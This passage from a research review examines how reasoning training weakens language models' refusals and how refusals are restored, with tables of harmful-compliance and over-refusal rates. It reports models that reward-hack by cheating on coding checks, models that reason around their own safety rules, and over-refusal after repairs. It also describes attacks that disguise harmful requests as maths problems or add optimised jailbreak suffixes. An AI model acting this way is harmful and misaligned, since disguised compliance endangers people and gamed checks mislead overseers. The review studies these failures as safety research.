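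"Only reinforcement learning" describes just the training that a developer added, though, and the starting model may already have lost its refusals. Nemotron appears to descend from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, so distillation could have removed its refusals before Nvidia began training. The same doubt applies to any model whose reinforcement learning began from a pretrained model.

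The two studies also count harm differently. Yong and Bach use a low cutoff, while Cho's classifier requires an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. A model that often partly helps with harmful requests would look bad in the first study and acceptable in the second. Testing Cho's RLVR models with Yong and Bach's method would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

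The stability of OLMo-3's moral directions through reinforcement learning agrees with Cho's results, but it isn't a measurement of refusals.

### Audits that compare training methods

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o as the judge. It compared each distilled model with the chat model its developers started from.

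| Chat model | Refused | Reasoning model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.2% | OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0% | OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0% | s1.1-32B | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | R1-70B | 89.2% |
| No matched model | – | QwQ-32B | 95.0% |

QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, refused as often as the chat models. This may support Cho, but nobody outside the company knows QwQ's refusal rate before that training, or whether safety training restored it afterwards. Zhao, Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the change without intermediate checkpoints. QwQ refused only 10.7% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 13.3% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

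The distilled models differ greatly. R1-70B lost about 6 points and s1.1-32B about 46, even though R1-70B was trained on about 800 times as many examples. On WildJailbreak, R1-70B refused more often than its chat predecessor, 28.3% against 19.5%. The number of training examples evidently doesn't determine the size of the loss. The content of the examples might, as might the starting model's size and original training, since all three differ between R1-70B and s1.1-32B.

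Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) audited 15 models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, including five chat baselines, and sorted the reasoning models into three groups. Their supervised group contains only s1.1 models, but Zhao, Sui and colleagues classify the s1.1 model they tested as distilled. Developers trained the models in both the supervised and distilled groups to reproduce written reasoning, so the difference between Kini's results for these groups is better understood as a difference between the s1.1 and DeepSeek recipes than between two methods.

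The audit found no consistent ranking. The table gives group averages for ordinary prompts, without any attempt to provoke bad behaviour.

| Measure (lower is better) | Chat models | s1.1 models | Reinforcement learning | Distilled DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score when continuing a toxic text | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Answers expressing a stereotype | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
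| Refusals to judge everyday moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Kini and colleagues compared all three groups of models on toxicity and bias. The s1.1 models produced the most toxic text, while the models trained with reinforcement learning agreed most often with stereotypes. But they tested refusal of harmful requests only in the distilled group, where the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 20%, so their study can't show which training method weakens refusal most.

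The last row may be relevant to how refusals fail. Models of the s1.1 type refused most harmless moral questions, yet in other studies they answered many openly harmful requests. If these were real refusals, they would suggest that the models had not forgotten how to refuse but were refusing the wrong prompts. But the same group also gave almost no correct answers to ordinary news questions, so some of the apparent refusals may reflect a more general failure to answer.

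The reinforcement-learning group does not cleanly exclude distilled models either. It includes two versions of Qwen3-4B, although Yamaguchi and colleagues treat the closely related Qwen3-8B as distilled. It also includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, which seems to have started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, not from the chat model Kini and colleagues compare it with.

Their measurements of drift fit that suspicion. They estimated the KL divergence between each 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the chat model by sampling responses from the reasoning model and comparing how probable each model made them:

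| Prompts | s1.1 | DeepScaleR | Distilled DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news questions | 294 | 8 | 12 |
| Everyday moral questions | 410 | 19 | 27 |
| Toxic text to continue | 474 | 346 | 357 |

DeepScaleR and the distilled model have similar values in every row, as we would expect if one was derived from the other. The s1.1 model moved much further on the first two kinds of prompt.

Kini and colleagues suggest drift, measured by KL divergence, as a warning sign for lost safety. It does pick out s1.1, but the distilled model in the last row had drifted by 357 on toxic text, while the distilled group's toxicity score was only 2.6 points above the chat models'. KL divergence adds up over every token, so a model that now writes a long trace in a new style scores high even if its answers are no worse. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model's refusals have changed.

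### The case for forgetting

Most researchers studying reasoning models consider simple forgetting an unlikely explanation, because the models still describe the harm. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for forgetting in *When Thinking Backfires*. They argue that mathematical reasoning and refusal depend partly on the same neurons (individual units in a model's feed-forward blocks), so training one skill overwrites the other. Their study used only supervised training.

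The researchers fine-tuned eight models on mathematics and measured their rate of harmful compliance, counting answers that GPT-4.1 scored 3 or higher out of 5. Training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions, raised the rate by about 5 points on average. Training on the same texts with the reasoning replaced by a copying task lowered it by 0.05 points, so exposure to mathematical text was evidently not the cause of the increase.

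The style of the reasoning mattered more than its presence. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite longer GSM8K solutions in two ways. One version added lazy habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first answer, relying on the familiar option, or following only part of an instruction, and the other removed them. Both sets of traces were similar in length and contained nothing about harm.

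Training on traces with the lazy habits raised harmful compliance in all eight models, by 15 points on average. Without those habits, compliance fell in five models, and the average increase was about 2 points, nearly all due to one model. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces may therefore pass on ways of reasoning that weaken refusal, which could explain why some sets of traces do much more damage than others. The results are also compatible with rationalisation, since a model that has learned to look for support for its first answer may do the same when that answer is to comply with a harmful request.

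To find the shared neurons, the researchers reworded harmful requests slightly so that the models would refuse more reliably. They looked for neurons that were more active on the reworded versions and then set those neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Change in harmful compliance | Change in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to refusal | +13.3 points | −18.2 points |
| Same number, chosen at random | −2.2 points | −7.3 points |

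The neurons matter for both mathematics and refusal, so training that alters them for mathematics could plausibly damage refusal. But a neuron can matter for both because it matters for nearly everything the model does. Random neurons are a weak comparison, since many do little. A better comparison would be neurons that are just as active but unrelated to refusal.

### Does the overlap predict lost safety?

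Yan and colleagues next measured how these neurons changed during training. They calculated how much activity had shrunk on harmful requests (a) and how much it had grown on mathematics (b), then combined the two:

combined shift = 2ab / (a + b)

This is high only if both changes are large. With a = 4 and b = 4 it is 4, but with a = 7.5 and b = 0.5 it is about 0.9, although a + b is 8 in both cases. A high value should therefore indicate that a model has gained mathematical activity at the expense of refusal.

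This number had a correlation of 0.89 with the increase in harmful compliance over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B's training. The average correlation over four models was 0.65. The table also includes some of the alternatives that were tried.

| Measure of change | Correlation in Qwen3-4B | Average over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Combined shift, refusal-linked neurons | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Combined shift, random neurons | −0.67 | 0.06 |
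| Growth on maths alone | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests alone | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The fourth row fits the theory poorly. If models complied because refusal-related activity had faded, the fading alone should track the increase in compliance, but on average it hardly does. Most of the predictive power comes from growth on mathematics, which may simply reflect how long training has gone on, and harmful compliance can rise over the same period for other reasons. The correlation is also less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because eight checkpoints from a single run aren't independent observations.

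The study does not support the idea that reasoning training erases a model's knowledge of harm. In Qwen3-4B, probes separated harmful from harmless inputs throughout the layers, with thinking on or off. The signals for refusing and complying overlapped within the reasoning trace, and after fine-tuning on reasoning they were harder to separate elsewhere too. If this kind of training makes a model forget something, it seems to be part of the refusal response.

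Forgetting also can't explain everything that Yan and colleagues observed. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 23.1% of requests with thinking on and 7.6% with thinking off. Its weights were identical in both conditions, so it must still have been able to refuse the extra requests. Gradual overwriting of shared neurons could contribute to the loss of refusals, though probably only modestly, given the 5-point average effect. A larger part could come from the model failing to use the ability it still has.

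### Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance

All of the training above was meant to improve reasoning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* instead tests reinforcement learning that rewards the harmful answer itself. This is the bad case in Cho's theorem, where the unsafe path succeeds.

The researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering them fully, but penalised it for complying with the same requests in plain language. They then tested the model on requests it had not seen. Harmful answers to requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps, while harmful answers to plainly worded requests barely rose. Harmful answers also rose somewhat for requests written as code, a form that training had not rewarded.

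The model still refused plain requests, so neither a general loss of the refusal response nor a general loss of harm recognition can explain this pattern. Training seems to have made refusal depend on the form of the request, as we would expect if mathematical wording now triggered a competing signal or blocked the usual one. The penalty on plain requests preserved those refusals, so the experiment can't show how far the damage would have spread without the penalty.

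The researchers also gave GPT-OSS-20B what they call character training before the harmful training. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it a written constitution with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. Halfway through the 120 steps of harmful training, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of the mathematical requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two rates were roughly equal. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some prompts limited the rate to 65%.

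A model that learned a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule doesn't explain the resistance. After the opposing training, reminding the models of their constitution before the request or at the start of the trace didn't bring the rate near its old level. In R1-8B, by contrast, one word at the start of the trace prevented most harmful answers. Refusals may be easier to recover when they disappear as a side effect of imitation than when training deliberately punishes them.

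Ordinary RLVR can involve a milder form of the same conflict when the checking program has a loophole. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and its cheating rate on new programming tasks with no honest solution rose from 3% to 38%. Character-trained models also learned to cheat on such tasks. The reassuring result for RLVR therefore applies to rewards that measure success at a harmless task, and may not extend to rewards that the model can also earn by breaking a rule.

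### Compliance without an argument

The two kinds of model seem to fail to refuse in different ways. The character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the other models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes the character-trained models as reasoning around their rules rather than forgetting them. In one trace, a model decided that a shiv was only a small weapon. The original GPT-OSS-20B often treated a seriously harmful request as a standard optimisation problem and solved it.

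Part of the difference may come from how the models learned to write traces. Character training included example traces that considered the constitution, so the character-trained models had a habit of mentioning their rules. A model that mentions a rule against harm and still has to reach the rewarded answer must explain why the rule doesn't apply. GPT-OSS-20B had less of this habit and could reach the same answer without mentioning a rule. Both kinds of model ended up complying at about the same rate, which suggests that such an explanation was not essential to the failure.

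If GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning trace doesn't mention harm, the model may no longer have recognised the harmful request behind the mathematics. Before the opposing training, it gave harmful answers to only 8% of such requests, so it probably recognised most of them as harmful then, though it may have failed to help with some for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the mention of harm from a trace without changing whether the model recognises it. Suppose a model names the harm in eight traces out of ten. It refuses in six of those eight and complies in the other two, and it complies in both traces that don't name the harm. Rewarding compliance therefore reinforces four traces, only two of which name the harm. Since 80% of all the traces name the harm but only 50% of the rewarded ones do, training will make naming it rarer, even though the model recognises harm in the same requests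 as before.

The study made no internal measurements, so it can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could do so by applying a probe to the same mathematical requests before and after training, with harmless mathematics problems as a control. If the probe still detected harm in the traces that don't mention it, GPT-OSS-20B would be an example of rewiring through reinforcement learning. If the probe's harm reading had fallen to the level of the harmless problems, training would have taught the model to overlook harm in mathematical form.

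## Restoring refusal, and what quick recovery shows

One word at the start of the trace can make R1-8B refuse, but someone has to insert it every time. Developers would rather train the model to refuse on its own, and several groups have found that this takes surprisingly little training. A model that relearns to refuse within minutes may never have lost the ability, so the speed of recovery might help explain why refusal failed.

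### The argument from speed

Stated in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If reasoning training had erased a model's knowledge of harm, the model would need a lot of further training before it refused harmful requests again.
2. Models refuse harmful requests again after very little further training.
3. So reasoning training did not erase their knowledge of harm.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come close to making this argument in *AlphaAlign*. They greatly improved several models' safety with fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and suggest that the training drew out an understanding of safety that the models already had. Yin and colleagues reason in the other direction. They start from their evidence that R1-7B and R1-8B still intend to refuse, and predict that a few well-chosen examples will repair both models.

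The conclusion follows from the premises, but "a lot" and "very little" mean nothing without a comparison. Refusing is also a simple behaviour that any model able to hold a conversation might learn quickly. Even a sound version of the argument would rule out only erasure. It would leave open whether the model had forgotten how to refuse or had stopped connecting harm with refusal.

### Fifty examples that prevented the loss

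Yong and Bach added safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems used to train s1.1-7B, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. The safety examples were random samples from STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about published usage policies before answering. With only 50 of them, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and did no worse at mathematics and science. The same method lowered the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% in a Llama model.

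Yong and Bach started again from the Qwen chat model, which already refused nearly all of these requests, so the 50 examples prevented a loss of refusals. They describe this as restoring the model's guardrails, but the experiment did not restore anything. The second premise depends on a model losing its refusals and then regaining them.

The safety examples made up less than 5% of the training mixture, and they protected refusal without any measured harm to reasoning. This is evidence against a strong version of the forgetting account, in which mathematics and refusal depend on the same neurons, so that improving one must weaken the other.

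Using more than 50 safety examples hardly helped. The Llama model's rate on StrongREJECT was 8.1% with 50 examples and 7.8% with all 1,000. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, it was 24.6% with 50 and 21.4% with all 1,000.

### Seven hundred examples with a large cliff

Yin and colleagues repaired reasoning models that were already trained. For each harmful prompt in a training set, they calculated a misalignment score by subtracting the refusal score at the end of the trace from the score on the plateau before it. For example, a prompt with a plateau of 0.95 and a final score of 0.12 gets a misalignment score of 0.83. They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on the prompts with the highest misalignment scores, and compared this selection method with others. The table shows harmful-compliance rates.

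| Training examples | How the researchers chose them | JailbreakBench, R1-8B | JailbreakBench, R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B | WildJailbreak, R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| About 40,000 | The whole training set | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 21,566 | Keyword rules | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 5,616 | A safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
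| 700 | Largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives two figures for the share of training data needed to restore refusal. The abstract's 1.7% corresponds to the run with 700 of 40,000 examples. The introduction gives 1.3%, which would be about 520 examples, and reports harmful compliance below 5%. The results table has no run of that size, and in the 700-example run, harmful compliance fell below 5% on only one of the four tests.

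At four examples per update, 700 examples amount to 175 updates, so these two models did recover quickly. But the comparison doesn't show whether the cliff contributed to the recovery, because it has no control with 700 randomly chosen examples. Yong and Bach's 50 examples were a random sample and worked well, though in an easier task. If 700 random examples worked as well as the chosen ones, the recovery would not be evidence about the cliff.

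### A repair that leaves the weights alone

Yang and colleagues trained far less of the model. They added a new token to its vocabulary, placed it at the start of the trace, and trained only its embedding, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model, 4,096 of them in R1-8B. They started from the embedding of the word "Safety" and trained on 1,000 examples. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2% in R1-8B and from 49.2% to 4.8% in R1-7B.

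A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request gave rates of 41.9% in R1-8B and 64.9% in R1-7B, about 5 and 16 points worse than with no token at all. So the repair depends on intervening where the refusal signal drops.

This is better evidence against erasure than the speed of any repair. 4,096 numbers are probably too few to hold a new understanding of fraud, weapons, hate speech and other harms. If the repaired model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, it must be using weights it already had to tell them apart. The last part of this section covers whether it does both.

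### Training on refusals the model wrote itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained a model on its own refusals. They gave a frozen copy of the model harmful prompts, each preceded by an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and telling the model to refuse. The copy wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each prompt, and a safety classifier discarded the unsafe responses. The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses, along with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

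In R1-8B, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 26.5%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen3-8B, which had less to repair, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 38.4% to 7.4%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The distilled models could already write reasoned refusals when the training data was collected, before the repair, so they had not lost the ability to refuse. But the instruction labelled the request as harmful, so these refusals don't show that the models recognised the harm themselves.

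Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the instruction. They sampled five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing this filter, while one it handles safely 30% of the time has a 0.2% chance. The training set was therefore mostly requests the model already refused, and training on them did not help. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-compliance rates and the over-refusal rate went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for the full method.

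Removing the reasoning from the refusals also mattered. R1-7B's average was 43.7% before training, 29.5% after the full method, and 44.4% when the training refusals had no traces. A bare refusal is probably a poor match for a model that has learned to reason before every answer. (In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the traces made the average slightly better, so this isn't a general rule.)

Recovery was also far from complete in some models. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell only from 82.1% to 74.1% on StrongREJECT. Anyone who treats quick recovery as proof that knowledge survived also has to explain this model's slow recovery.

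### What the speed depends on

Two of these papers used the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples to restore refusal in R1-7B, and measured the result on StrongREJECT with the same safety classifier. Harmful compliance fell from 49.2% to 0.2% in Yang's tests, but only from 63.6% to 47.9% in Lee's. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), while Yang and colleagues list all 7 billion parameters as trained. Although both papers used the same model and examples, Yang's result looks as if the model still had the knowledge it needed to refuse, and Lee's as if it had lost most of it.

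The algorithm matters too. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee's method reached an average of 29.7% after about three hours, including the time to generate the data, while reinforcement learning from a safety classifier's scores reached 37.0% after 21 hours. The size of a repair also depends on whether one counts the numbers changed or the updates made. The trained token changes the fewest numbers, but training it for R1-8B took about 1,875 updates, more than ten times as many as the 700-example repair.

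Training on safe answers can make a model less safe. SafeChain is a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 responses that a filter classified as safe. Training Qwen3-8B on it raised the model's harmful compliance from 5.8% to 38.3% in Yang's experiments, and from 4.5% to 39.0% in Lee's.

Lee and colleagues' mathematics suggests another reason to be careful about speed. For a given prompt, let α be the probability that the model's own response passes the safety filter. Among all the ways of responding that always pass, the one closest to the original model keeps its safe responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the original, measured as KL divergence, is

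distance = −ln α

If the model already responds safely half the time, the distance is 0.69. If it does so once in a hundred attempts, the distance is 4.6. R1-8B answers many harmful requests safely on some attempts and harmfully on others, so on those requests reliable refusal is a short step from what it already does. Its quick recovery may partly reflect how many refusals remained, whatever caused the failures. (The distance does not translate directly into a number of updates, but a small change in behaviour should generally be easier to train than a large one.)

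### A model that nobody had taught to refuse

The first premise should be tested against a control model that has had no refusal training. If the control learns to refuse just as quickly, quick learning can't show that an earlier refusal response survived.

AlphaAlign includes something close to this. Zhang and colleagues labelled each training prompt harmful or harmless, and had the model write a short safety assessment followed by an answer. A program then checked the answer for stock refusal phrases. The model was rewarded for refusing harmful prompts and penalised for refusing harmless ones, and the assessment's content did not affect this reward. In the full version, a second reward favoured helpful answers to harmless prompts.

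For the control, AlphaAlign-Zero, the researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model without chat or safety training, and used only the safety reward. The model began to identify harmful requests early in training, and it refused fewer harmless requests as training went on. It ended up safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chat model Alibaba's Qwen team built from the same pretrained model.

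The control isn't perfect. The prompt told the model to assess safety first and supplied the wording of the refusal, so the model only had to learn when to refuse. Pretraining text may also contain refusals by earlier chatbots. Zhang and colleagues did not train a reasoning model in the same way, so there is no learning curve to compare with the control's.

Even so, the experiment makes the argument much weaker. Models learn to recognise harm in pretraining, and a model that recognises harm can apparently learn to refuse in a couple of hundred steps, even if it never refused before. Suppose a model would recover quickly with 95% probability if its link between harm and refusal had been cut, and with 90% probability if it had forgotten how to refuse. Observing quick recovery would then multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

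The case against erasure is stronger, because AlphaAlign-Zero started with its harm recognition intact. A model without that recognition would have to learn from a few hundred examples what fraud, stalking and bomb-making have in common. We expect that to be slow, though nobody has made such a model and measured how long it takes.

A small experiment would show how much the speed of recovery depends on a history of refusal. Researchers could train R1-8B to refuse questions about birds, using as many examples as the safety repairs used. The model recognises birds and has presumably never refused to discuss them. If it learned to refuse these questions as quickly as it relearned to refuse harmful requests, then quick recovery would show only that the model can recognise what it is being trained to refuse.

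Lee and colleagues assume that a model already has safety knowledge from earlier alignment, and they warn that their method may fail on pretrained models without it. Running the method on both R1-8B and the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B would test this.

### Deciding in advance what counts as quick

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) offers a more careful version of the argument, based on mathematical reasoning. Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions, used once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After a short, harsh round of training on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other stayed at 94.7%.

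To find out whether the damaged copy had lost its skill, Sheikh trained both copies on new mathematics problems and measured how much of the gap between them closed after k updates:

R_k = 1 − (gap after k updates / gap before)

Before running the experiment, Sheikh registered that the skill would count as suppressed rather than lost if five updates closed at least three-quarters of the gap. One update took the damaged copy from 59.3% to 84.7%, closing about 72% of the 35-point gap. After five updates, or 160 examples, R was 0.98.

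The undamaged copy barely improved with the same training, so the recovery was not a general gain from extra practice. Sheikh also trained the damaged copy for 20 updates on responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. That closed 98% of the gap too, even though it could hardly have retaught the subject.

Sheikh relates this to work by Jain and colleagues (2024), who found in controlled settings that fine-tuning covers a model's abilities with a thin layer of new behaviour instead of removing them. On that view, a little more training can take the layer off.

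In an earlier test in the same study, whenever the damaged model stopped too soon, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue. This recovered only 41% of the loss, which meant the skill was lost by the test's registered criterion. The training experiment overturned that conclusion, so failing to restore refusals with a prompt or a steering vector should count as only weak evidence of erasure.

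The method would need changes to work for refusal. Its first premise is believable for competition mathematics, which nobody learns from 160 examples, but refusal is easy enough to learn that AlphaAlign-Zero acquired it from scratch. The most useful control to borrow is therefore the training without mathematics. Researchers could train R1-8B to decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information, and see whether it began refusing harmful requests again. If it did, and still answered harmless ones, the repair examples could not have taught it which requests were harmful.

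### Better judgement or more caution

A model that refuses everything would pass every test of harmful compliance, so researchers have to show that a model became more selective before claiming that a repair reconnected recognition to refusal. The trained token raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 11.6% in R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% in R1-7B. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that the safety interventions it tested mostly shifted models towards over-refusal.

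A rise in over-refusal doesn't by itself mean that the repair added only caution. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it, gives a way to check. Suppose every request produces some internal push towards refusal, and the model refuses when the push exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the pushes for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

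d = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares and leaves d unchanged. Only a better separation of harmful from harmless requests raises d.

Before the repair, R1-8B avoided giving a harmful answer to 62.7% of StrongREJECT requests and refused 5.2% of harmless requests, so d = 0.32 − (−1.63) = 1.95. With the trained token, these shares rose to 97.8% and 11.6%, and d rose to 3.2. The table shows the same calculation for Yang and colleagues' other results.

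| Repair | R1-8B: harmful answered, harmless refused | d | R1-7B: harmful answered, harmless refused | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3%, 5.2% | 1.9 | 49.2%, 13.2% | 1.1 |
| Safety phrase at the start of the trace | 10.5%, 22.4% | 2.0 | 24.6%, 38.0% | 1.0 |
| SafePath (fine-tuning on that phrase) | 2.6%, 74.8% | 1.3 | 6.4%, 54.8% | 1.4 |
| Trained token | 2.2%, 11.6% | 3.2 | 4.8%, 37.2% | 2.0 |
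| STAR-1 (fine-tuning on 1,000 examples) | 0.3%, 25.2% | 3.4 | 0.2%, 41.6% | 3.1 |

The safety phrase barely changes d in either model, so it seems to work by making them more cautious about everything. SafePath has much the same effect in R1-7B, but it makes R1-8B less selective. The trained token does more than lower the threshold for refusing. A lower threshold alone would have raised R1-8B's refusals of harmless prompts to about 53% while reducing its harmful answers to 2.2%. For R1-7B, refusals of harmless prompts would have risen to about 70%.

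These values are rough because they count every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal, and they compare openly harmful requests with harmless ones written to sound dangerous. The rates near zero are based on one or two prompts. Still, the trained token produced a large improvement without changing the model's weights. The simplest explanation is that R1-8B and R1-7B could already separate harmful from harmless requests better than their answers showed. This supports rewiring far more directly than the speed of recovery does. However, R1-7B is not well repaired, since it now refuses more than a third of harmless prompts.

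DirectRefusal, which trains models on refusals with a fixed, minimal trace, had the opposite result in Lee and colleagues' tests. R1-8B's harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 0.6%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 50%. Its d was about 2.5 before and after the training.

The trained token also worked less well against disguised requests. R1-8B still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of WildJailbreak prompts and to 25.3% of prompts with an optimised nonsense suffix. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing whether the model judges the request to be harmful. In those cases, repairing the link to refusal won't be enough, because the model has not recognised the harm.
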